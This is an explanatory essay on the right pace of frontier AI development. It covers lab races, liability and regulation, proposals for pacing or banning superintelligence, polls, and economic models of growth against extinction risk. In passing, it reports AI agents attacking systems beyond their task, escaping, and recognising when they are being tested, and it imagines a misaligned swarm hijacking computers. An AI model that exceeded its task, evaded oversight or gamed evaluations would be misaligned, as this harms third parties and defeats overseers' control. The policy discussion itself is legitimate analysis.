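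The model also assumes that precautions always slow a company down. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that an AI must be safe in at least some respects to be useful. Zuckerberg and Sacks rely on the same objection. If customers pay for reliability, some precautions help a company win, and it will take those even in a race. Companies would then be pressed to skip only the precautions that customers don't pay for, such as monitoring agents during internal tests or waiting for an outside evaluator to finish. These may be the precautions that matter most for the worst risks.

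### What companies have done

OpenAI has allowed for something like team A's response to team B. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 OpenAI updated its safety framework, which sets out its precautions for dangerous models, to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. This could discourage a rival from cutting corners, since OpenAI might quickly do the same and erase the advantage. But it could also let the least careful company lower the standard for the others.

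Companies have also held back to their own disadvantage. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety and security concerns, and Zuckerberg noted that Meta hadn't first asked its rivals to do the same. Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

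Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for such reasons. He also writes that good practices spread through competition for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and likens it to Adam Smith's invisible hand, though he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

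These cases count against a literal reading of the race model, in which a company with a narrow lead couldn't risk any such delay. But the delays lasted weeks rather than years, and OpenAI's didn't settle whether Astra was safe. The outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell, according to 80,000 Hours, and the company released the model anyway.

Pausing may also come to set a company back further. A company that pauses for a month today loses about a month to its rivals. If a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, the rival might make several months' progress in that month. Companies would then be less willing to pause, even if they had become more worried.

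### Is there a market to leave alone?

Governments already influence the pace of AI in ways that have little to do with a free market. For example, the US government lifted its early-summer restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models after informal negotiations with the companies. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who call this kind of intervention "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Companies can't easily plan around such orders if they can't predict them.

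Governments are also large customers, and one of them punished a company for the kind of careful behaviour that Zuckerberg expects customers to reward. Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense barred the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without human involvement. The department later found the contract's restrictions too onerous, and when Anthropic wouldn't drop those two, it cancelled the contract and named Claude a supply chain risk, according to Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. The department usually reserves that label for companies such as China's Huawei, and its contractors can't use Claude for at least some of their work.

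Subsidies and faster permits push AI to advance faster, export controls push it to advance more slowly, and nobody knows how fast it would advance without any of them. "Leaving it to the market" can still mean that a government doesn't aim for a particular pace. But the government has to decide who pays when an AI system hurts someone, because a market can't work without such rules.

### Liability instead of regulation

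Sacks thinks that product liability rules can replace an approval process for AI models. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought it necessary, but to stop asking for approval rules that would supersede product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has reason to find the right precautions itself, and it knows more about its models than a regulator does. It would also have reason to slow down when a model seems dangerous, without anyone setting a speed for the industry.

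Liability rules don't have to be light. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will apply strict product liability to standalone software, so victims won't have to prove that the maker was careless. In the United States, a blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, calls liability the most suitable policy tool for many AI risks. The post responds to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who fears that state courts would apply inconsistent rules, lack the technical knowledge to judge cases and put small developers at a disadvantage.

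Dean Ball, who drafted much of the White House's AI plan, raises a different objection in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*. He argues that the United States has eliminated or severely limited the liability that providers of foundational technologies face for what others do with them. A power company, for example, isn't responsible for every crime someone commits using electricity. Applying this approach to AI would protect useful general-purpose models but also remove much of the pressure on developers to prevent misuse.

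Very large harms are a more serious problem, because no company can pay for them. If a risky practice has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, the expected harm is $10 billion. But a company that could pay at most $1 trillion before going bankrupt has an expected bill of only $1 billion, so it has too little reason to stop. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the expected bill is zero, because nobody would be left to sue.

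Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes making companies pay for creating such a risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose the same practice has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident that does $10 million in damage. Because the company has only a one-in-ten chance of paying, a court would have to award $90 billion after the minor accident to make it face the missing $9 billion. That is 9,000 times the damage. A commentary from LawAI defends extra damages of this kind, but acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to award high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened.

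An article in Lawfare treats liability as important but secondary to regulation, and prefers regulation if a government can have only one. Bryan and Teodoridis think economic theory favours liability after harm occurs over bans beforehand, because regulators know so little about new technology. But they accept advance restrictions for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. They also cite work by Acemoglu and Lensman suggesting that when harms are irreversible, it can be better to keep a technology out of high-risk sectors until it has proved safe elsewhere.

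Amodei wants both liability and AI laws. He would keep existing liability in full, so that obeying an AI law wouldn't protect a careless company from lawsuits, but he disagrees with "those who claim that liability is enough alone". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage on the blog thezvi, agrees, arguing that the incentives don't line up.

Sacks is closer to this position than his attacks on Amodei suggest. He told Bloomberg that some transparency and audit standards would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). So both men would keep liability and add outside audits, but Amodei would also let someone outside the company block a model before it does harm.

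## Why do some want AI to advance more slowly?

Customers and courts can respond to an AI system only after it exists. People who want slower progress fear that this will be too late for the most dangerous systems, and think researchers, governments and the public need more time before anyone builds them.

For years, even people who thought AI might kill everyone seldom proposed slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) describes how people around her spent about 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, gave up, and still dismissed a slowdown as too ambitious. She thought this was a double standard, because persuading people to hold back isn't obviously harder than building a safe machine that can take over the world before someone else builds a dangerous one. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI, but thought the first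 guess should be "probably".

Many of the objections to slowing AI that Grace collected assume that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. She replies that people often do. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria were killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, even without an explicit agreement not to. People also neglect valuable technologies without meaning to. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

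She disagrees with people who told her that a slowdown would need something like a world government, arguing that people can coordinate without one. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because almost nobody thinks it would do them any good. Similarly, if everyone believed that a superintelligence would kill its makers, they wouldn't need a treaty to stop them from building it. Others call a slowdown futile because it can't last forever, but she replies that even a few years' delay would be worthwhile.

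Her examples show that restraint is possible, though the vaccine ban also shows that it can lead to deaths. They are weaker evidence that AI can be restrained, because companies expect enormous profits from it and disagree about the danger. They also don't answer another objection on her list, that careful developers would slow down while reckless ones carried on. Countries that hold back from human cloning lose little if another country goes ahead, but their restraint may not protect them from a dangerous superintelligence built elsewhere.

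### Time for safety research

Amodei didn't sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause, and he still thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have done much with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

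By September 2026 he thought the time had come, because AI was speeding up the development of better AI and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. (Others dispute how much AI is speeding up its own development, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*) He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

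His argument against the 2023 pause covers only research on models. Governments could have used the time to set up regulators and find ways to verify a slowdown. Neither task requires a model that can deceive people. The employees who signed the pacing statement in 2026 were still asking for tools to verify a slowdown.

Amodei now believes that using an extra year or two to advance alignment before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. He would also spend the time on improving AI companies' operations, on testing, and on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

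Whether a year or two is enough depends on how fast such work lowers the risk. In Bostrom's example, research lowers it by a tenth each year, so a risk of 20% would still be about 16% after two years. To halve the risk in two years, research would have to lower it by 29% a year.

Safety research could plausibly move that fast if AI does much of it. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, cite a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to work on an open AI safety problem. The models improved performance by 97% and the researchers by 23%. But that project had a score to improve, whereas nobody can reliably score whether a model has the right aims. Tests also become less informative when a model can often recognise that it is being tested, as OpenAI's Astra can.

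How much a delay would help also depends on the kind of problem. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to assume that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. This assumption fits the Hugging Face break-in fairly well. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, and a company can improve its monitoring in much less than a year. But if the main danger is that nobody knows how to align a system far more intelligent than people, two years might achieve little. Amodei's claim is believable for accidents like the one in July, but he gives no evidence that it holds for superintelligence.

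Amodei's comparison with bacteria also matters for when to slow down. If researchers would learn more in a year with better models to study, it might be best to wait. He doesn't want to wait because he thinks models could become dangerous within months. Someone who expects that to take ten years could agree with everything else he writes and still think 2026 is too early.

### Time to notice harm

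Slower progress could also give people time to find problems while they can still fix them. Suppose a company needs two weeks to find out that its agents have escaped. If it trains a much stronger model every six months, it can fix the fault before the next model is ready, but if a stronger model is ready every two weeks, the fault may already have spread to it. Fist and Khan can't rule out that automated research would one day produce weekly or even daily jumps as large as Claude Mythos' leap in hacking.

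Slower AI progress gives people more time to learn from small harms, but only if those harms come before a large one. They often do in computer security, where companies can also let defenders use a new model first to find and patch flaws before attackers get the same capability. In biology, however, the first attack with an engineered virus could be a catastrophe, and people can't be patched against a new virus the way software can. Slower progress would help against such an attack only if governments used the time to stockpile protective equipment and build other defences without waiting for a warning.

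Slowing frontier development also does little about the harm that existing models cause. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other AI ethics researchers objected that the 2023 letter ignored present misuse in favour of hypothetical threats, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

### Time to decide

Amodei adds that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would allow more time for public debate. This argument would apply even if AI were perfectly safe, because people might still want to decide how much work to hand over to machines.

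The case for slowing AI depends on governments using the extra time, but their record is poor, and they might do little with another year. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that more than three years after the 2023 letter, Congress had done little to rein in the AI industry.

Without rules designed in advance, governments could end up deciding in a panic. Fist and Khan expect that serious harm from automated AI research would lead the public to demand action, and that politicians might respond with badly designed laws. Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow research but also keep people from using AI to cure diseases or raise economic growth. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks governments will eventually try to pace AI, and will use a flawed method if nobody has worked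 out a better one. All three want the rules designed before anyone decides whether to use them, which takes some time but doesn't require a slowdown now.

### Pacing, pausing and banning

People who accept all these arguments can still disagree about how much to slow down. Pacing, a conditional pause and a permanent ban differ most when nobody can tell whether a system is safe. Pacing would let companies carry on slowly, while a conditional pause would make them wait until researchers had met the agreed safety standard. A permanent ban would apply whatever the test results, unless supporters of the technology got the law repealed.

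Leicht compares pacing to "flattening the curve", with development going faster when security and resilience are good and slower when they aren't. He thinks a pause would be a blunder if development later resumed under worse conditions, for example because of an overhang. He also writes that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, which makes it easy to support but hard to assess.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think people can have most of what they want from AI without it. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* bases this case on a distinction between three properties of AI systems: autonomy, generality and high capability. A system with one of them is usually easy to control, and a system with two needs more care. The paper proposes that no one build systems that fully combine all three, and that developers focus on "tool AI" that leaves people in charge. Medicine,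 for instance, already has many brilliant researchers, who could make faster progress with better tools.

Keep The Future Human concedes that slowing down would delay cures and calls this "a real cost". The argument for waiting anyway is that the decision is reversible. People can still build a superintelligence once they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone will get the benefits then, but by rushing they might lose everything. "Almost everyone" is too optimistic if the wait is long, since more than 600 million people would die in ten years at the current death rate. The argument is strongest for people who think the risk is high or who give a lot of weight to future generations.

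This is also an argument for a ban that can be lifted, like the one in the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. When they announced their bill on 3 September 2026, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

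The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

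Sanders and Casar argue that their bill holds AI companies to their own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all wrote that they would stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. The sponsors say that none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. Sanders compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, and says the sensible response is to brake rather than "ease up on the gas pedal". Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

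The effect of a ban on superintelligence depends heavily on how the law defines it. Sanders and Casar's first summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might have outlawed models that millions of people already use. By the time they introduced the bill on 23 September, they had narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity. Even under the narrower definition, a court would have to decide what the domains are and how many count as "most".

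The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won the midterm elections, but Trump could veto it.

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting both a pause and a stop: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. If he stopped believing this, he writes, Anthropic would stop. The first reason counts against a pause by democracies alone, but much less against one that China also observed and inspectors could verify. The second counts more against a permanent ban than against a short pause. He therefore disagrees with Sanders and Casar mainly over whether companies can learn to build superintelligence safely while they keep advancing towards it.

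Some safety researchers doubt that Amodei's plan for pacing AI development would work. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models one by one will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, according to Common Dreams. They worry that the plan would give companies a stamp of approval to carry on. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that the plan's waiting periods for self-improving AI are too short, and that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. If they are right, pacing could reassure the public without reducing the danger much.

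### Could a slowdown serve the companies?

Some people who want AI to advance quickly also favour pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums this up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a saying popular in the US military. The original saying means that hurrying causes mistakes, which take longer to correct than doing the job carefully would have taken.

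Precautions speed up AI progress on average if they prevent more delay than they cause. Suppose that without extra precautions, an accident has a 10% chance of provoking a two-year ban on frontier training. The expected delay is about ten weeks. Precautions that take six weeks and remove this risk would make progress faster on average. If they took six months, progress would be slower, though they might still be worthwhile for other reasons.

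In a related argument, Fist and Khan write that limiting automated AI research for a while needn't slow innovation as a whole, because companies could move staff and computing power to spreading AI through the economy and making further automation safe. But companies would do this only if they wanted to or if governments gave them a reason to.

Companies may want a slowdown because it could be good for business. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the calls for pacing may be sincere but would also help the leading companies strategically, because they need time to catch up with the progress of their own models. A slower race would also cost them less, and new rules could make it harder for smaller companies to enter.

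Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers with the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Alberto (2026) reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times was also suspicious, calling the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

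In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) takes Amodei's concern more seriously but doesn't think Amodei can reconcile it with his own interests. He notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He also doubts Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank examiners, since bank examiners are effective only because a government can impose serious penalties.

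Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes much of Amodei's second essay but would judge Anthropic by its lobbying. According to Bullock, the only federal bill the company had supported was a draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. The draft is much weaker than what Amodei now recommends. Anthropic could answer Bullock by supporting a bill as strict as Amodei's recommendations.

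A company can profit from a true warning, so its financial interest is little evidence about whether AI is dangerous. That interest does matter for who should write the rules. If a leading company benefits from slowing its rivals, it shouldn't decide how much they must slow down. Sanders and Casar don't sell AI models, though they have political interests.

### What the public says

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast. In a poll that AP and the research centre NORC published in October 2026, 64% of US adults called the pace of AI development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats thought it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

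Earlier polls gave respondents different choices. The table draws on Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

| Poll | Respondents | Choices and answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Slow down AI development: 72%; speed it up: 8% |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | US public | Get AI right, even if progress is slower: 77%; advance rapidly despite errors: 23% |
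| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered US voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks: about 80%; advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |

The 72% in 2023 and the 64% in 2026 come from different questions, so the fall doesn't show that support for a slowdown has declined. Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down, or the other way round. The 2023 poll was also conducted for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours caution. The Axios Harris question makes caution easy to choose, since few people want errors. The Fox News question is fairer because it gives a reason for speed, but respondents still chose caution by four to one.

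People may also have different kinds of speed in mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told AP that he was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Those trucks could take his job even if nobody trained a more capable frontier model. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Slowing the development of frontier models might help keep AI under human control but would do much less to protect workers.

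Respondents to these questions didn't have to say whether they would accept a year's delay to a new cancer drug, lower economic growth or a Chinese lead in AI to slow AI down, or how much safer AI would have to become in return. In the AP-NORC poll, most adults also considered economic growth highly important, and nearly half thought the same of competing with China. People can support these goals and slower AI development at the same time, but a government may have to choose among them.

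Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

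## What do economic models say about the best speed?

Economists who model the best speed for AI have to put numbers on trade-offs that pollsters leave out, such as how much risk to accept for faster growth or a longer life. Many of the numbers are guesses, so a government can't learn from a model how fast AI should advance, but people can use models to find out which guesses change the answer.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

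In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow much faster but might kill everyone. In each year that the AI is used, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a probability δ of extinction. Society chooses how many years to use the AI before switching it off for good. If people survive, their consumption then stays at the level it has reached.

To compare growth with lives, Jones measures both in years of consumption. A typical estimate of the value of a year of life in the United States is about $250,000. Average consumption there is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones calls this ratio v.

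One more year of AI makes people richer by a fraction g in every later year. It also brings a probability δ of losing all those years, each of which is worth v years of consumption. Another year of AI is therefore worthwhile as long as δ × v is less than g, and society should stop when

v = g/δ

The same rule follows from calculus. Using the AI for T years gives an expected wellbeing proportional to e^(−δT) × u(c), where u(c) is the wellbeing people get from consumption c, and c grows at the rate g. Expected wellbeing is highest when g × c × u′(c) = δ × u(c). Since v is defined as u(c) / (c × u′(c)), the condition becomes v = g/δ. Population size and the weight society gives to the future cancel out because they affect the gain and the loss equally.

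If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly existential risk, society should stop developing it when v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, reaches 10. This value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them relative to staying alive. How quickly it rises depends on how sharply the returns to consumption diminish.

Economists often assume log utility, meaning that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Then v = 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. v reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4, or when people consume about 55 times as much as today. At 10% growth, this takes 40 years. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, so society would accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

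If each doubling of consumption adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c and v is 7c − 1. Consumption then has to rise by only 57% for v to reach 10, which takes about 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. Wellbeing can never exceed 7, and the average American is already at 6, so even unlimited consumption would raise it by only a sixth.

In the table, the rows for yearly risks of 1% and 2% are Jones's own results. The other two come from putting different risks into his formula.

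| Yearly risk of extinction | Log utility: years of AI, total risk | Sharper diminishing returns: years of AI, total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% |
| 1.5% | 7 years, 10% | 0.9 years, 1% |
| 2% | Stop at once | Stop at once |

Under log utility, halving the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% makes society accept a higher total risk, because it runs the risk for many more years. Society would accept an even chance of human extinction in return for consumption more than a million times today's. Few people would take that bet, which is a good reason to doubt log utility when the stakes are this high. Jones rejects it for a similar reason, because it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

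Under either assumption, society shouldn't use the AI at all if the yearly risk exceeds 10%/6, or about 1.7%. So under log utility, society should use it for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, but not at all if the risk is 2%. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures, and nobody knows the real risk well enough to tell 1% from 2%.

Even if everyone knew the risk, people would disagree about whether to take it. Under the assumption of more sharply diminishing returns to consumption, someone who consumes half the US average would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% to get 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%. The poor have more to gain from growth than the rich, but neither group can accept or refuse the risk only for itself.

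Jones's model gives a stopping point rather than a speed. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so his "years" measure how intensively society uses AI. He also assumes that the yearly risk is constant. He notes that if safety research could lower it, it might be best to delay using the AI until further research no longer helped.

### What longer lives change

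An AI that could make the economy grow by 10% a year might also cure diseases. Jones examines this possibility in a second model, in which all the extinction risk comes at launch. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest risk that society should accept with the sharper diminishing returns.

| What a successful AI brings | Lives stay the same length | Life expectancy doubles to 200 years |
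|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 30.4% |

Doubling life expectancy raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does, because extra consumption becomes almost worthless once people have plenty, while an extra year of life is still valuable. In Bostrom's calculation, too, large risks were acceptable mainly because he assumed centuries of extra life.

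People who care more about the distant future should be more cautious if AI brings only wealth: when Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would live longer too. The 91% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of at most 50%.

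Jones compares launching the AI now with never launching it, so even a high acceptable risk doesn't mean that society should launch immediately. Suppose that the AI would double life expectancy and bring 10% growth, but has a 20% chance of killing everyone. This is below the 29% limit, so launching is better than never launching. But with Jones's other numbers, waiting five years would be better than launching now if it lowered the risk to 18.6%. Society would lose little by waiting that long compared with what it would lose through extinction, so a small gain in safety is enough to justify the delay.

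### Learning about harm by waiting

Another reason to wait is that nobody yet knows how harmful AI will be. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology while people are still learning how harmful it is. They model adoption, also called diffusion, and assume that the technology itself improves at a fixed rate whatever society does.

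In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that AI has seriously harmful uses. If it does, a disaster reveals the harm after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using AI by then can't go back to the old technology, and each of them suffers yearly damage worth between one and five times what it produces.

Every year without a disaster makes people more confident. By the model's learning rule, the estimated chance that AI is harmful falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch to AI once

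gain this year > μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current estimate that AI is harmful, λ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, η is the chance of being unable to go back, and L is the total cost of being stuck. At the start, μ × λ × η is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year. Sectors where being stuck would cost least should switch first, and the others should follow as μ falls. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later.

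They also find that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. It is best to reach full adoption in about 40 years if AI's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, but in almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

One reason is that a more capable AI does more damage when people misuse it. If society discounts the future at 4% a year, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year costs a total of about $71. If it grows by 3.8% a year, the total is $500. The other reason is that delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. A sector that waits misses the gains from the years it waits, but the AI keeps improving during that time.

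This effect depends heavily on the discount rate. At 6% instead of 4%, the two costs would be $29 and $45, so faster improvement would be a much weaker reason for caution. The model also leaves out that slow adoption would leave companies with less money to train better AI.

In sectors where the possible damage is smaller than what AI produces, the result is reversed, and faster improvement calls for faster adoption. A government that followed the model would slow adoption more in some sectors than in others. It might, for example, leave translation services alone but keep AI out of power grids for longer.

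In this model, companies adopt AI too quickly if they pay for only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it first in the sectors where it is most profitable, rather than where it is least harmful. A uniform tax would slow adoption but couldn't correct this order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest temporarily banning AI in the most dangerous sectors.

### Learning about harm through use

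Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about AI's harms over time, whether or not anyone uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows that the case for delay depends on this assumption. In his own model, people discover harms only by using AI, and are more likely to discover them the more they use it.

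An example with two periods shows the difference. Suppose that using AI everywhere for one period brings a benefit of 1 but has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 3. Gains and losses in the next period count for 10% less. Using AI now has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so it looks like a mistake.

But if people use AI now, they find out whether it is harmful. If they can withdraw a harmful AI, they have a 60% chance of gaining 1 in the next period and otherwise gain nothing. This is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 today, which brings the total to 0.34. If they don't use it, they learn nothing and still have no reason to use it in the next period, so they get 0.

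The answer changes if they can learn just as much by waiting, or if they can't withdraw AI once they have adopted it.

| How people learn | Can they withdraw AI? | Value of using it now | Value of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through use | Yes | 0.34 | 0 | Use it now |
| Through use | No | −0.38 | 0 | Hold back |
| By waiting | Yes | 0.34 | 0.54 | Hold back |
| By waiting | No | −0.38 | 0.54 | Hold back |

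If people learn whether AI is harmful by using it and can't withdraw it, but the chance of harm is 30% rather than 40%, the best choice is to begin with about 60% of the possible uses. This limits the damage if AI is harmful but still gives people a fair chance of finding out.

Both kinds of learning happen with real AI. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, revealed a danger during a test rather than in everyday use. Effects on jobs or children's education are much harder to discover in a laboratory. These effects may also be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

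For harms of this kind, a limited trial is better than either waiting or immediate use everywhere. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends running small experiments while the damage can still be limited, instead of pausing. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, and after a trial decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because the regulator can't observe how dangerous the developers think a system is.

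Gans offers his model as a reply to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which he describes as asking for a pause on AI adoption. But the proposed pause would have left existing models in use, so people could have kept learning from GPT-4. His argument is good against delaying the spread of AI whose harms are limited and reversible, but not against delaying a system that might kill everyone.

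### When going faster is safer

In Jones's first model, society can remove the risk of extinction by giving up AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, doubt that stopping technological progress would be that safe. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would still exist. If progress stopped and the yearly risk of catastrophe stayed at only 0.1%, the chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years would be 63%.

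State risk is the yearly risk that comes from the state technology has reached. The total state risk is the yearly risk in each state multiplied by the number of years the world spends there, summed over all the states. A stage of technology that lasts 50 years at 0.1% a year carries a total risk of about 5%. If the world gets through it twice as fast, the risk falls to about 2.5%.

Speeding up progress helps only if later stages are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect them to be, for the same reason that v rises in Jones's model: as people get richer, they value consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk would rise at first and then fall, much as pollution does in some accounts of economic development.

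In one simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and suddenly advancing all technology by ten years raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. If the advance carried an extra 1.1% risk of catastrophe, the gain would disappear.

Transition risk is the danger that comes from developing new technology. Suppose that progress becomes s times as fast and that this multiplies the yearly risk by s^ζ. The world also gets through each stage in 1/s of the time, so the total risk is multiplied by s^(ζ − 1).

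| Value of ζ | Yearly risk when progress is twice as fast | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halves |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 2 | Quadruples | Doubles |

In Jones's first model, ζ equals 1. Each step carries the same risk however quickly society takes it, so the model can't show whether a faster or slower approach would be safer. People who want pacing in effect believe that ζ is greater than 1 for frontier AI, because companies in a hurry have less time to find faults.

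State risk and transition risk can pull in opposite directions. Take a background risk of 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and add Jones's invented 1% as the risk from developing AI for a year at today's speed. If ζ is 2, the total risk of making one year's worth of progress is

0.1%/s + 1% × s

Total risk is lowest when s is the square root of 0.1/1, or about a third of today's speed. If the sizes of the two risks were swapped, it would be lowest at about three times today's speed. So whether slowing down is safer depends on whether existing technology or the rush to develop more is the greater danger.

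In a December 2025 version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that when rushing makes each step more dangerous, the safest rate of growth may be limited, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. They conclude that the safest rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Going faster would make people both richer and safer until they reached that rate, after which they would have to weigh extra growth against extra danger, as in Jones's model.

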